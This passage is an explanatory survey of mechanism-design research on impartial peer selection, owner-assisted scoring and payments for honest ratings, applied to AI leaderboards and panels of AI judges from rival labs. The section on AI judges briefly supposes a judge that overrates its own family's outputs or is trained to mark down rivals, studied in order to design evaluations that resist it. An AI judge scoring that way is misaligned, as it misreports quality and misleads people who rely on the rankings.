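Even if all five rivals nominate A, the permutation mechanism elects another system whenever A comes first in the order, which happens one time in six. A theorem by Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin, which Olckers and Walsh report, shows that some failure of this kind is unavoidable without a lottery. When each participant nominates one other and exactly one wins, no impartial rule can guarantee both that a participant with everyone else's nomination wins and that a participant with no nominations loses.

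With three labs, no such design can meet even the first guarantee. Suppose A's rater nominates B, B's nominates C and C's nominates A. Some system has to win, say A. If A's rater had nominated C instead, C would have had to win with both rivals' nominations, so A's rater would have changed A's place. The same argument rules out a win for B or C.

Lotteries soften the problem. Fischer and Klimm compare the winner's expected number of nominations with the number that the most popular candidate received, and look for the worst case:

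| Rule | If raters may abstain | If every rater nominates someone |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and candidates | 1/4 | at least 3/8 |
| Permutation mechanism | 1/2 | between 7/12 and 2/3 |
| Any impartial rule | at most 1/2 | at most 3/4 |

The ceiling of one half comes from a contest between two labs, A and B. If they nominate each other, a rule that treats them alike gives A at most a 50% chance of winning. If A's rater then abstains, A has the only nomination, but its chance must stay the same because its own rater cannot affect it. The winner therefore has no nominations at least half the time.

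Fischer and Klimm also generalise the split to k groups, which vote one after another on the systems in later groups. This guarantees (k − 1)/(2k), so three groups give 1/3 and six give 5/12. When every lab has its own group, the rule is the permutation mechanism.

These worst cases mostly involve very few nominations. According to Olckers and Walsh, when the leader has many nominations, a rule called the slicing mechanism gets close to the leader's full count. But splitting the labs into voters and candidates guarantees at most half that count, however popular the leader is, because half the time the leader is a voter and cannot win. All these figures measure popularity among the raters, which indicates quality only if the raters are well informed.

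Allowing more than one winner also helps. Under a rule by Tamura and Ohseto, the system with the most nominations wins, and so does a runner-up that is one nomination behind if its rater nominated the leader. That rater could have forced a tie by nominating another system, so the rule lets its system win anyway. The drawback is that if six labs nominate one another in a circle, all six win.

### Exact Dollar Partition

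A designer who needs a shortlist might run a single-winner rule, remove the winner and run the rule again. Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2019), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, show that this breaks impartiality. A rater can help a strong rival win the first round, which takes that rival out of the second. Their own rule, Exact Dollar Partition, fills the whole shortlist at once:

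1. Divide the labs into groups of nearly equal size.
2. Have each rater review some systems outside its group and divide one point among them.
3. Give each group a share of the shortlist equal to its share of all the points.
4. Round each share up or down by a lottery that makes the group's average number of places equal its share.
5. Fill each group's places with the systems that outsiders gave the most points.

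Each rater divides exactly one point among other groups, so it can't change its own group's share. It also has no say in the order within its group. The shares must be rounded by lottery, since no fixed rounding rule can stay impartial and always fill the planned number of places, as Aziz and colleagues prove.

Suppose six labs form three pairs, the designer wants to shortlist the best two systems, A and B, and all raters support the best systems they can. If A and B are in different pairs, both get in. If they are in the same pair, the other four raters can give that pair at most four of the six points. Its share is (4/6) × 2, or 1.33 places, so B gets in a third of the time. A random draw pairs A with B 20% of the time, so B misses the shortlist about 13% of the time overall. A plain split into two groups of three, with one place for each group, would put A and B together 40% of the time,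 and one of them would then always be left out.

These designs lose less accuracy in larger contests. Aziz and colleagues simulated a US National Science Foundation pilot in which applicants for research grants reviewed one another. With about 130 proposals in four groups and 30 grants, Exact Dollar Partition funded about one fewer of the top proposals than an ordinary count of the scores did. The comparison favors the ordinary count because the simulation assumed that applicants report honestly even when lying would help them. Across the settings they tried, Exact Dollar Partition picked 0.5% to 5% more top proposals than a plain split.

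### Separating jurors from candidates

Organisations often use a stricter version of the split. They choose the jurors in advance, consult only them, and pick the winner from the remaining participants. Niemeyer and Preusser (2025), in *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information*, call this a jury mechanism. In their model, each participant may have noisy private evidence about the others. They look for rules under which each participant does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

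They prove that a jury is the best such rule only when there are two participants and the designer may withhold the prize, or up to three participants and someone must win. Silva's rules for the costume contest beat a one-member jury when there are three contestants, but they are impartial only on average.

In larger groups, a fixed jury wastes information. The designer may have named A's rater a candidate, only to find that A is a weak system whose rater knows a great deal about the others. Better rules decide who counts as a juror according to what the raters report, but Niemeyer and Preusser show that finding the best one is computationally intractable in general. They propose a simpler alternative:

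1. Estimate each system's value from the other raters' reports only.
2. Rank the systems by these estimates and pick one at random from those above a cutoff.
3. Check whether that system would still make the cutoff if its own rater had praised the competition as highly as possible.
4. If it would, it wins. Otherwise nobody does.

This is close to the best possible rule when no single rater's information is crucial for judging a large share of the others, as in a research field with many specialties. It is a poor fit for a panel of six labs, because each rater may know a lot about all five rivals. Many systems would then fail the check, and the designer would often have no winner.

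### No reason to lie and no reason to be careful

Under an impartial rule, a rater that cares only about its own system's place gets the same result whether it reports honestly, randomly or spitefully. Any set of reports is therefore an equilibrium, including one in which every rater nominates the worst system it can. For this reason, Olckers and Walsh warn that impartiality alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

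Amorós and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that raters also want the other systems in the correct order. But in slow expert work like GDPval's, a rater who cares only mildly about the result might still skim the outputs. Fischer and Klimm suggest combining impartial rules with peer prediction, which would pay raters for informative reports.

Impartiality rules out tactics that help a rater's own system, but a rater that cares which rival wins may still vote tactically among the rivals. Suppose A's rater thinks C is the best candidate and D the second best, but expects C to get no other votes. It may vote for D to keep E from winning.

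### Friends and enemies

An impartial rule stops a rater from affecting its own system's place, but not the places of other systems. Suppose one company owns labs A and B, and the designer makes A a voter and B a candidate. A's rater can't help A, so it votes for B, which has the same owner. If it instead wants a rival lab, C, to lose, it votes for whichever candidate is most likely to beat C.

Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, study this problem for a prize with one winner. The participants all know which of them deserve the prize, but the designer doesn't. Any two participants are friends, enemies or neutral towards each other. Each wants most to win, and after that wants its friends to win and its enemies to lose, whether or not they deserve it. Bloch and colleagues look for rules that make honesty a dominant strategy and always choose a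 deserving winner if there is one.

If the designer knows who is neutral towards whom, such rules exist whenever every two participants have a third who is neutral towards both. For six labs, they work like this:

1. Each rater says which systems deserve to win.
2. To decide A's chance, the designer reads only the reports of raters who are neutral towards A. If any of them rejects A, A can't win.
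3. Otherwise, the designer counts the systems that pass the same test using only those raters' reports. If two pass, A wins with probability one half.

Each rater's report affects only the chances of systems it is impartial about. Suppose the raters of A and B are friends, those of C and D are enemies, and there are no other ties. The raters of C, D, E and F then decide whether A deserves to win. The rule relies heavily on all four knowing the truth, because one mistaken rejection excludes A. If each recognised a deserving system 90% of the time, with independent errors, a deserving A would pass only 66% of the time.

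Bloch and colleagues find that similar rules work, under stricter conditions, when the designer knows only the friendships or only the enmities. If the designer knows none of the ties, no rules work with four or more participants. The proof for four labs compares two situations. In the first, only A deserves to win, and A and B are enemies. In the second, only D deserves to win, and C and D are enemies. All other pairs are neutral.

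1. Start with honest reports in the first situation, so A wins for certain. Replace the report of A's rater with the one it would send in the second situation. A still wins, because its rater can't affect A's chance.
2. Replace the report of B's rater in the same way. If this lowered A's chance, B's rater would gain by lying in the first situation. A therefore still wins.
3. Now start with honest reports in the second situation, so D wins. Replace the reports of D's and C's raters with those from the first. By the same reasoning, D still wins.
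4. Both routes end with the same four reports, but A and D can't both be certain to win.

The designer then has to settle for something weaker. One option is to draw two systems at random and let the other raters vote between them. Another is to draw one rater and let it choose a winner from its friends, or from the neutral systems if it has no friends. Suppose there are six labs and each system has a 50% chance of deserving to win. If no lab has friends or enemies, the drawn rater can choose a deserving winner 97% of the time, while the vote succeeds 75% of the time. If the labs form three friendly pairs, the drawn rater must name its only friend, which is deserving 50% of the time, while the vote still succeeds 75% of the time.

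Bloch and colleagues get a more precise result by assuming that alliances are consistent, so that a friend's friend and an enemy's enemy are both friends. With at least four labs and known ties, honest and accurate rules then exist only if all the labs are friends or if they form at least three clusters with no ties between them. No such rule exists for two rival blocs. Nor does one exist for two blocs of friends that are neutral towards each other, because every lab belongs to one of the blocs.

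### How conferences divide papers by conflict

This problem is more complicated at machine-learning conferences, where authors also review, often submit several papers and have co-authors. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2018) represents these ties as a *conflict graph*, which links each reviewer to every paper in which that reviewer has an interest. Its method, Divide-and-Rank, tries to split the graph into two parts with no links between them. The reviewers in each part then judge only the papers in the other.

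Each part also needs enough reviewers. If every paper needs at least λ reviews and nobody can review more than μ papers, each part can contain at most μ/λ papers for every reviewer in the other part. The organisers use the reviews to rank each part separately, then merge the two rankings by giving each part a fixed set of positions, spread evenly from top to bottom. Reviewers can't move any paper they have a conflict of interest with, because they don't influence its position within its own part or the positions reserved for that part.

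If ties connect everyone, the graph can't be divided and the method fails. Xu and colleagues checked for this among the 489 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2017. Counting only authorship as a tie, they found 253 separate clusters. The largest contained 133 papers and 371 authors, so the graph could be divided.

Large clusters are still inconvenient, because the best reviewers for a paper often belong to the same cluster as its authors. Xu and colleagues found that removing the 50 most connected authors, about 3.5% of the total, from the reviewer pool while keeping their papers in the competition reduced the largest cluster to 18 papers. On data from the 2018 conference, dividing the reviewers caused an 11% drop in a standard measure of how well their expertise matched the papers.

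The same remedy could work for labs. Suppose six labs, A to F, are connected in a chain because each lab's rater has ties to its own system and the next one, except F's rater, who has a tie only to F. If the designer drops C's rater, who links C and D, but keeps system C in the ranking, the chain splits into two groups, one with A, B and C and the other with D, E and F.

Authorship ties are unusually easy to record. Xu and colleagues did not include links through employers, supervisors or investors in these counts. Including them would make the clusters larger.

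### Panels of AI judges from competing labs

An important advantage of impartial rules for AI judges is that they don't require the judges to respond to incentives. If a judge's verdicts can't affect its own family's place, a judge that sincerely overrates its family's outputs can't raise that place. A lab also can't improve its own place by training its judge to mark down rivals.

The designer has to group raters by ties between their models as well as between their companies. If C's developer built its judge on B's open-weight model, B and C belong in the same group. Aziz and colleagues point out that Exact Dollar Partition also withstands collusion between raters in the same group, since none of them can affect the place of any system in that group. A bias between families in different groups would remain, and the designer would have to correct for it statistically.

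A full ranking of a few systems is harder. Suppose six labs each supply a judge, and the designer uses Divide-and-Rank with systems A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other. Nine of the 15 pairs of systems have one system in each group, so no judge compares them. If the correct ranking is A, B, C, D, E, F and the first group gets the second, fourth and sixth positions, the published ranking is D, A, E, B, F, C, which puts the third-best system last. Xu and colleagues prove that such errors are small compared with the length of the list when hundreds of papers are divided independently of quality, but their guarantee doesn't cover a list of six.

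Asking neutral outsiders to merge the two rankings can let A's judge affect A's place again. Suppose the outsiders repeatedly compare the top remaining system from each list and put the better one next in the final ranking. If D, in the other group, is better than A, A's judge can try to get a weak system, F, to the top of that group's list. If this works, A beats F and takes first place without being compared with D.

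Drawing new groups for every prompt also lets a judge affect its own system's place. Each prompt's contest can be impartial, but the overall ranking depends on how many prompts each system wins. When A is a voter and B and C are candidates, A's judge can vote for C even if B's output is better. The vote doesn't change A's number of wins, but if it makes B lose the prompt, A may finish ahead of B. If places matter to the labs, the designer has to draw the groups once and keep them for the whole evaluation.

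Using fewer judges also makes the comparisons that do take place less accurate. Suppose each judge picks the better of two outputs 82% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of the three judges in the other group is right 91% of the time, compared with 96% for all six if they were all unbiased. The difference is smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, and larger if the judge who knows a type of output best is in the group that doesn't judge it.

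The designer can keep more of the panel by certifying systems instead of ranking them. Each system could earn a certificate if judges without ties to it prefer its outputs to fixed reference answers on, say, 60% of prompts. Every judge could then assess every system it has no tie to, and a lab that cared only about its own certificate would gain nothing by marking down a rival. An art competition that Olckers and Walsh describe offers some support for this. Participants gave direct competitors lower scores when the winners had to split the prize, but not when any number could win and each winner received the same amount.

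## Asking a developer to rank its own models

Impartial rules ignore what a developer reports about its own place. But many developers have several models on the same leaderboard, and they may know the order of those models better than anyone else. We can't trust a developer to compare its best model with a rival's, but it usually has less to gain from claiming that its small model beats its large one.

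Weijie Su proposed asking authors who submit several papers to a conference to rank them, and Hays and colleagues adapted the idea to developers with several models on an AI leaderboard. In both versions, owners rank only their own entries, and outsiders still supply the evidence for comparing entries from different owners.

### The isotonic mechanism

Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, considers an owner with n items. Item i has a true quality Ri, and reviewers give it a score yi = Ri + zi, where zi is noise. The owner ranks the items before seeing any scores. The organiser then looks for corrected scores r1, …, rn that minimise

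(y1 − r1)² + (y2 − r2)² + … + (yn − rn)²

under the constraint that no item's corrected score is higher than that of an item the owner ranked above it. The corrected scores therefore stay as close as possible to the reviewers' scores while agreeing with the owner's order. Statisticians call this calculation isotonic regression, which gives the *isotonic mechanism* its name. In practice, the organiser averages neighbouring scores that contradict the ranking, and repeats this until no contradictions are left.

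Suppose a lab's models A, B and C have true qualities of 8, 6 and 4, but receive noisy scores of 6, 7 and 4. The lab honestly ranks them A, B, C. Since A scored lower than B, both get their average, 6.5, and C keeps its 4. The sum of the squared errors falls from 5 to 2.5. Su proves that a correct ranking never increases this sum.

If the lab had ranked them C, B, A instead, C and B would first have been averaged to 5.5. That is still below A's 6, so all three would then have been averaged to 5.67. The scores add up to 17 under any ranking, so a lie can only change how the points are spread, not raise the lab's average score.

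Su proves that an honest ranking gives the owner the highest expected payoff under three conditions:

- The owner knows the correct order of its items.
- The noise follows the same distribution for every item.
- The owner's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each item, and each extra point on an item is worth at least as much as the point before it (in other words, the payoff is convex).

An owner with convex utility prefers scores that are spread out, but a false ranking usually forces more averaging, which brings them closer together. Su argues that convexity is a reasonable assumption for conferences because a best-paper award is worth far more than an ordinary acceptance. His result also covers an owner who cares only about its top-rated item, which may describe many AI labs.

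The owner has to commit to a ranking before seeing the scores. In the example, the order B, A, C would have left B with its full 7, which a lab that cares only about its top score would prefer to 6.5. But the lab couldn't have known that B would get a lucky score, and before the reviews came in, A was more likely to score higher.

Owners would exaggerate if asked for the quality of each item. Su proves that only questions about how the items compare with one another can get honest answers from every owner of this kind. A lab with a single model therefore can't contribute anything. A lab that is unsure of the exact order can sort its models into tiers of fixed sizes, and honesty is still its best strategy.

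The convexity condition can easily fail. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives an example in which an author has three papers of quality 2, −1 and −1 and wants as many accepted as possible. The reviews are accurate, and the conference accepts scores of 0 or more. An honest ranking gets one paper accepted. If the author ranks the best paper last, each score is replaced by the average of the three, which is 0, and all three papers are accepted. A lab would have the same incentive if a large customer approved every model above some minimum score.

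Leaderboards may also violate the condition on noise. A new model with few votes has a less certain score than one that has been on the site for months, and Su's theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Trying it on conference papers

The evidence on how well owners rank their own work is about research papers. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked authors at a large machine-learning conference to rank their own submissions, and received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers (*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*). To measure accuracy, they used the rankings to correct one randomly chosen review score per paper, then compared the corrected score with the average of that paper's other reviews.

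The rankings reduced the mean squared error, especially for authors with many papers. It fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors who ranked two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17. But authors' rankings often differed from the reviewers' scores. For 42.2% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as high as the highest-ranked one. Noise in the reviews probably explains part of this.

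The authors who ranked their own papers knew that their rankings wouldn't affect any decisions, so the experiment is weak evidence about honesty. Only 59.4% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it affected decisions. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that authors might favour a graduating student's paper or rank a borderline paper above one they expected to be accepted. A lab might similarly favour the model it is about to sell.

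ICML cautiously began using the rankings in 2026. According to Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, the conference flags papers whose corrected scores differ greatly from their original ones, and the officials who oversee the reviews decide whether to look at those papers again. The officials don't see whether the correction raised or lowered the score, so an author can't count on a flag to help a paper. In May 2026, Su and colleagues expected to report the results later that year.

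### Why entering copies can pay

Conferences can treat the set of papers as fixed, but an AI developer can decide how many versions of a model to enter. Hays and colleagues study developers who enter *clones*, identical or nearly identical copies of a model. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers entered two identical copies on Arena and one ranked several places above the other. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped, so luck could explain the gap.

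Cloning helps a developer because rankings depend partly on luck. Each copy collects its own votes, and the developer can advertise whichever copy does best. If ten labs each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one lab enters three copies instead, its chance rises to 3/12, or 25%. With ten copies, its chance is 10/19, or about 53%.

Each copy also competes against all the other models and slightly changes their fitted scores, which can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, the extra chance of winning from a copy outweighs this side effect if two conditions hold. The model must have a real chance of winning a leaderboard that matters to the developer, and there must be a real chance that none of the developer's existing entries wins it.

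They then simulated votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. Some models climbed seven or more places with a single clone. Gains were larger for models with many close competitors and in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. The best and worst models gained little. The simulated voters all followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the problem doesn't depend on biased or careless voting.

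### You-Rank-We-Rank

To remove the advantage of cloning, Hays and colleagues propose a mechanism called You-Rank-We-Rank:

1. Each developer ranks all its own entries.
2. The leaderboard fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes as usual.
3. Each entry's corrected score is the lowest among its own fitted score and those of the entries its developer ranked above it.
4. The leaderboard sorts all entries by corrected score.

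If a developer ranks its models A, B, C and their fitted scores are 1480, 1500 and 1450, the corrected scores are 1480, 1480 and 1450. The isotonic mechanism would have given A and B 1490 each.

An invented example shows why the mechanism takes the minimum instead of the average. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true score is 100, and each copy is equally likely to get 110 or 90. The developer has to rank one copy first without knowing which will be lucky. The last three columns show the developer's best score under each rule.

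| First-ranked copy | Other copy | No correction | Averaging | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 110 | 90 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 90 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | | 105 | 102.5 | 100 |

A single entry would also average 100, so the second copy gives the developer no advantage under the minimum rule. Averaging removes only half of the advantage. The leaderboard doesn't need to detect clones, which would be difficult because developers can disguise a copy with small changes.

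Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can gain at most a small amount over entering each distinct model once, whatever rankings the developers submit. They describe the possible gain as shrinking with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so halving it takes four times as many votes. The proof also requires a large number of models, because an extra entry affects the other scores more when there are few models. In the simulations, cloning a model gained almost nothing on average, though a few models rose by up to about two places.

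### What it does for accuracy

If developers rank their models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error among the models' scores. The correction gives each model the lowest estimated score among itself and the models ranked above it. That estimate differs from the lowest true score in the same group by at most the largest single error, and when the ranking is correct, the lowest true score is the model's own.

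This guarantee covers only the largest error, so the mechanism can still make other scores less accurate. Suppose A is unlucky and scores 15 points below its true quality, while B, ranked just after it, gets exactly the right score. If A's score is lower than B's, the mechanism lowers B's score to match. The largest error is still 15 points, but B's score is now wrong too, and B may fall behind rivals that it should beat.

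In the simulations, such losses were smaller than the gains. When developers ranked their own models correctly, You-Rank-We-Rank produced a ranking closer to the true order than the usual method did in all six Arena categories tested, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models.

Hays and colleagues also simulated developers who make mistakes, by adding random noise to the model qualities that determined their rankings. For a list of about 300 models, the noise put between 30 and 400 pairs in the wrong order. The mechanism still beat the usual method at most noise levels and lost its advantage only when the number of misordered pairs roughly matched the number of models.

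That is a fairly mild test, because a list of 300 models contains 44,850 pairs, so 300 mistakes put less than 1% of pairs in the wrong order. The simulations therefore support the mechanism for developers who are mostly right, but not for those who are guessing. An unsure developer could first collect votes in private, a service Arena already offers. It would need relatively few votes, since it only has to compare its own models. The public ranking would have to use fresh votes, because otherwise the developer could choose a model for its lucky score.

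### The open-weight counterexample

Even a developer that knows the correct order may have a reason to misreport it. Hays and colleagues describe a developer with two models of similar quality, a closed-weight model A and a slightly weaker open-weight model B, whose parameters anyone can download. Neither has a realistic chance of topping the overall leaderboard, but B could top the leaderboard for open-weight models, where A isn't eligible.

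Suppose A's true score is 1405 and B's is 1400, and noise independently raises or lowers each score by 10 points with equal probability. The best rival open-weight model has a score of 1398, which we treat as certain. If the developer falsely ranks B first, B beats the rival whenever noise raises B's score, which is half the time. If the developer honestly ranks A first, noise must raise A's score too, because otherwise A scores 1395 and pulls B down to the same score. B then beats the rival only a quarter of the time.

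Lying doubles B's chance of winning without sacrificing anything the developer cares about, since A could not have won any leaderboard. But it misleads anyone choosing between the two models, because the overall leaderboard can no longer show A above B.

### What remains of the guarantee

This lie doesn't affect the protection against clones, which doesn't depend on honest rankings, but it invalidates the accuracy guarantee. Hays and colleagues prove that the gain from misranking shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate, because A's score settles near its true value and is no longer a threat to B. They concede that the mechanism is least needed when votes are plentiful.

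Shrinking the gain from lying to zero also doesn't give the developer a reason to tell the truth. With unlimited votes, B wins the open-weight leaderboard whichever model the developer ranks first. If the developer still ranks B first, the basic mechanism never scores A above B, no matter how many votes come in.

One variant addresses this second problem by applying the developer's order only to models whose confidence intervals overlap. Once there are enough votes to separate the intervals for A and B, the developer's claim no longer affects their order, so the ranking eventually becomes correct whatever developers report. While votes are scarce, the intervals still overlap, and the developer in the example still gains by lying. The variant also slightly weakens the guarantee against clones, because the intervals may be wrong.

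Another variant removes the reason to lie by correcting the scores separately on each leaderboard. A doesn't appear among the open-weight models, so it can't lower B's corrected score there. On any leaderboard, the developer's highest corrected score belongs to the eligible model it ranked first, so it does best to rank its strongest eligible model first. Hays and colleagues state that honesty is then optimal with any number of votes, provided the developer enters each model once. The site has to define every leaderboard in advance, and two leaderboards may show the same pair of models in opposite orders, which could confuse users.

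Both variants still assume that developers care only about coming first. A developer that wants as many models as possible in the top ten might not rank its flagship first, because if the flagship does badly by chance, every model ranked below it can place lower too. It might instead put first a model that is less likely to do badly. Hays and colleagues leave payoffs for lower places to future work.

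Live leaderboards create another problem because models arrive one at a time. A developer could enter a clone, wait for its score, then enter another clone ranked above the first, and repeat this until one scored high by chance. The minimum rule wouldn't prevent this, since the newest clone would have no model ranked above it to lower its score. The site could require developers to rank new models below their old ones, but then a better model could never score higher than its predecessor.

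## Paying raters for accuracy when they have a stake

Most of the methods so far give a rater no reason to be accurate beyond an interest in the ranking itself. A designer with a budget can also pay for accuracy. Payments can make careful work worthwhile and, if large enough, outweigh a rater's stake in the result. To measure accuracy, the designer needs trusted answers or other raters' reports to compare against.

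Researchers have tested some of these payments in preference surveys and used related scores to evaluate and train language models. The examples below extend this work to labs and contractors, using invented numbers.

### Checking a sample against trusted answers

Suppose a trusted panel has already settled one comparison in ten, and the raters don't know which ones. The designer pays $20 for every checked comparison that a rater gets right. A rater who is certain that B is better than A loses an average of $2 (a tenth of $20) by reporting the opposite. If the rater believes with probability p that B is better, the expected loss is $2 × (2p − 1). A rater who is 82% sure would lose $1.28 on average, and one who is 55% sure would lose 20 cents.

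The same payment rewards effort, but only weakly. A rater who tosses a coin earns $1 per comparison on average, and one who is right 82% of the time earns $1.64. The extra 64 cents might pay for a minute's reading. If a comparison takes an hour and the rater values their time at $60 an hour, the bonus would have to be $1,875 to make the work worthwhile. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) mentions recent work that applies spot checks to comparisons and also concentrates on effort.

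A rater affiliated with A has the most reason to lie in comparisons that affect A's rank, so the designer should check those comparisons more often. The trusted answers used for checking must come from people with no stake in the ranking, who are often scarce.

### Bonus-penalty payments for comparisons

Peer prediction replaces the trusted answers with other raters' reports. The simplest version pays two raters when they agree, but they can then earn the full payment by both choosing whichever answer is listed first. A rater who expects to be in the minority also has a reason to hide their honest opinion.

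Chen, Feng and Yu avoid the first problem by comparing reports on *different* pairs. With three outputs, the first rater compares A with B, the second compares C with B, and the third compares C with A. Let s₁ be +1 if the first rater reports "A over B" and −1 otherwise. In the same way, s₂ is +1 for "C over B" and s₃ is +1 for "C over A". The designer pays the first rater

s₁s₂ − s₁s₃

The first product is a bonus for matching the second rater, and the other is a penalty for matching the third:

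| Second rater | Third rater | Payment for "A over B" | Payment for "B over A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | +2 | −2 |
| C over B | C over A | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | C over A | −2 | +2 |

The first rater earns 2 when the three reports put C between A and B, and loses 2 when they form a cycle. Chen, Feng and Yu point out that an honest report gives the three reports the best chance of forming a consistent ranking rather than a cycle.

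Raters can expect to earn more by answering truthfully. Seeing that A beats B is evidence that A is good and B is bad, so a third output, C, is more likely to beat B and less likely to beat A. This requires the raters' judgments to satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if A beats B in more than half of all comparisons and B beats C in more than half, then A beats C more often than in either of those pairings. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. Chen, Feng and Yu also assume that the outputs look equally promising before anyone examines them, and that raters make independent errors.

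Suppose all six orders of outputs A, B and C are equally likely. Raters recognise the better of two outputs 70% of the time if the two are next to each other in the order, and 90% of the time if they are first and last. If the first rater finds A better than B, the chance that the second rater says "C over B" rises from 50% to 58%, and the chance that the third says "C over A" falls from 50% to 42%. The honest report therefore earns 2 × (0.58 − 0.42) = 0.32 on average, which is 0.64 more than the −0.32 earned by the opposite report.

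Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that it pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy. If nobody looks at the outputs, everyone earns zero on average. But if everyone reports the opposite of what they see, they earn as much as if they were honest, and no payment rule can prevent this without more information about the likely signals. Comparing their reports with a few trusted answers would expose that strategy.

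The assumption that the outputs look equally promising can fail when raters recognise a famous model. Suppose everyone is nearly sure the order is A, C, B, but one rater then notices a serious error in A and thinks B is better. That rater still expects the others to say "C over B" and "A over C", and so expects to be paid more for saying "A over B". Hiding the makers' names helps here too.

The method can also require extra comparisons, because each pair needs two related ones. Chen, Feng and Yu show that the number of distinct comparisons grows at most sixfold. A leaderboard that already compares every pair needs no new ones. The researchers tested the payments on people's preferences for sushi and on data from the music site Last.fm. Neither dataset fitted the assumptions perfectly, but honest reports still had an advantage over dishonest ones.

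### Paying for agreement on whole rankings

When raters examine several outputs together, as they often do, a simpler payment is possible. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, compare each rater's ranking with that of one other rater, chosen at random. The rater's pay depends on how many pairs of outputs the two rankings place in the same order. If one rater submits A, B, C and the other A, C, B, they agree on two pairs out of three.

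The main assumption is that a rater's evidence about any two outputs is more likely to favor the better one than the worse one, whatever the evidence about the other outputs. The outputs must again look alike before any evidence comes in, but some raters may be more reliable than others.

Under these conditions, if the other raters are honest, an honest ranking is at least as likely as any false one to reach any given level of pay. This is a stronger guarantee than higher average pay, because even a cautious rater who would accept a lower average to avoid a bad outcome has no reason to lie. The payment also suits raters who have seen much more than they report, such as reviewers who form detailed opinions of each output but submit only a ranking.

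Paying for agreement brings back the coordination problem, since raters who all list the outputs alphabetically earn the full payment. Chen, Feng and colleagues' proof that honesty pays best assumes that raters have no outside labels to coordinate on. The designer would therefore have to shuffle the outputs separately for each rater and remove the makers' names. The bonus-penalty payment is better suited to projects where each rater sees only one pair. The ordinal payment needs at least two raters to examine the same outputs.

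These payments are designed for raters who already have their evidence. Manyika and colleagues want a payment that also gives raters a reason to gather it. They define three properties a mechanism should have, concerning truthful reporting, effort, and equilibria among uninformed raters. They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it has all three, but they have not yet done so.

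### What it costs to outweigh a stake

None of these payments takes account of a rater who gains from the ranking itself. Suppose a false report raises the chance of a favourable ranking by d, and that ranking is worth B to the rater. The lie is then worth d × B, so honesty needs an expected payment loss from lying of at least

d × B

Suppose an evaluator ranks two evenly matched systems by 351 votes. One vote decides the result only if the other 350 are tied, which happens about 4.3% of the time, so d is 0.043. A contractor who expects $500 of extra work if the client's system wins gains about $21 on average by lying on one comparison. A lab employee whose shares and bonus would be worth $20,000 more if the lab's system wins gains about $850.

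In the bonus-penalty example, a lie costs the rater 0.64 units of payment. To deter lying, one unit would have to be worth about $33 for the contractor and $1,330 for the employee. Few people would accept a job in which they might owe money, so the designer would also have to add two units to every payment to keep it from going negative. An honest contractor would then earn about $77 per comparison, and an honest employee about $3,090. The total for all 351 votes would be about $27,000 if they all came from such contractors and $1.1 million if they all came from such employees.

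Collecting more votes reduces the payment needed to deter each lie but raises the total cost. With 10,001 votes, d falls to 0.8% and the employee gains only $160 from a lie, but the total rises to about $5.8 million. An impartial rule costs much less because it makes d zero for the place of the rater's own system. If the rater cares about nothing else in the ranking, even a small payment for accuracy is enough to deter lying.

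The figure of 0.64 is also an average over close and easy comparisons. A rater who finds two outputs almost equal loses almost nothing by reporting the wrong one as better, while d × B stays the same. Raters therefore lose the least by lying in close comparisons, where a lie can also change the ranking most.

### Why a finite budget can't remove the problem

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2024) prove an impossibility result for experts who have a stake in the decision they advise on, whom they call *recommenders*. In their main example, climate scientists tell a city how likely a flood is, and the city decides how much to spend on barriers. Some of the scientists have ties to construction companies. The city later sees whether a flood happened and pays each scientist according to how accurate their report was.

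When recommenders have a stake in the decision, no combination of payments and decision rule with a finite budget can guarantee the decision that honest reports would have produced, unless that decision doesn't depend on the reports. This theorem applies to any decision rule and any payments that would make recommenders honest if they had no stake. The decision maker can't simply subtract the effect of the stakes without knowing their size.

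To apply this to a ranking, suppose a trusted test will later show whether A or B is better. One rater reports the probability that A is better, and the designer puts A first in the published ranking with that probability. The rater gains $10 if A comes first, and the designer has a budget of $1,000. Under the payment rule that Wüthrich and colleagues propose, exaggerating the probability by x costs the rater about $167 × x² and gains $10 × x. A small enough exaggeration is always profitable, because halving it halves the gain but quarters the cost. The rater earns the most by exaggerating by about three percentage points.

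To keep the error at three points, the budget must be 100 times the stake, or $50,000 for the contractor and $2 million for the employee.

A leaderboard normally puts A first whenever A is more than 50% likely to be better, rather than putting A first 90% of the time when A is 90% likely to be better. The decision therefore jumps at 50%, and decisions that jump are much harder to protect from raters' conflicts of interest. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that for some beliefs the decision will be wrong by at least a sixteenth of the jump, however large the budget and however small the stake. Here the jump is from 0% to 100%, so for those beliefs A's chance of coming first will be off by at least six percentage points.

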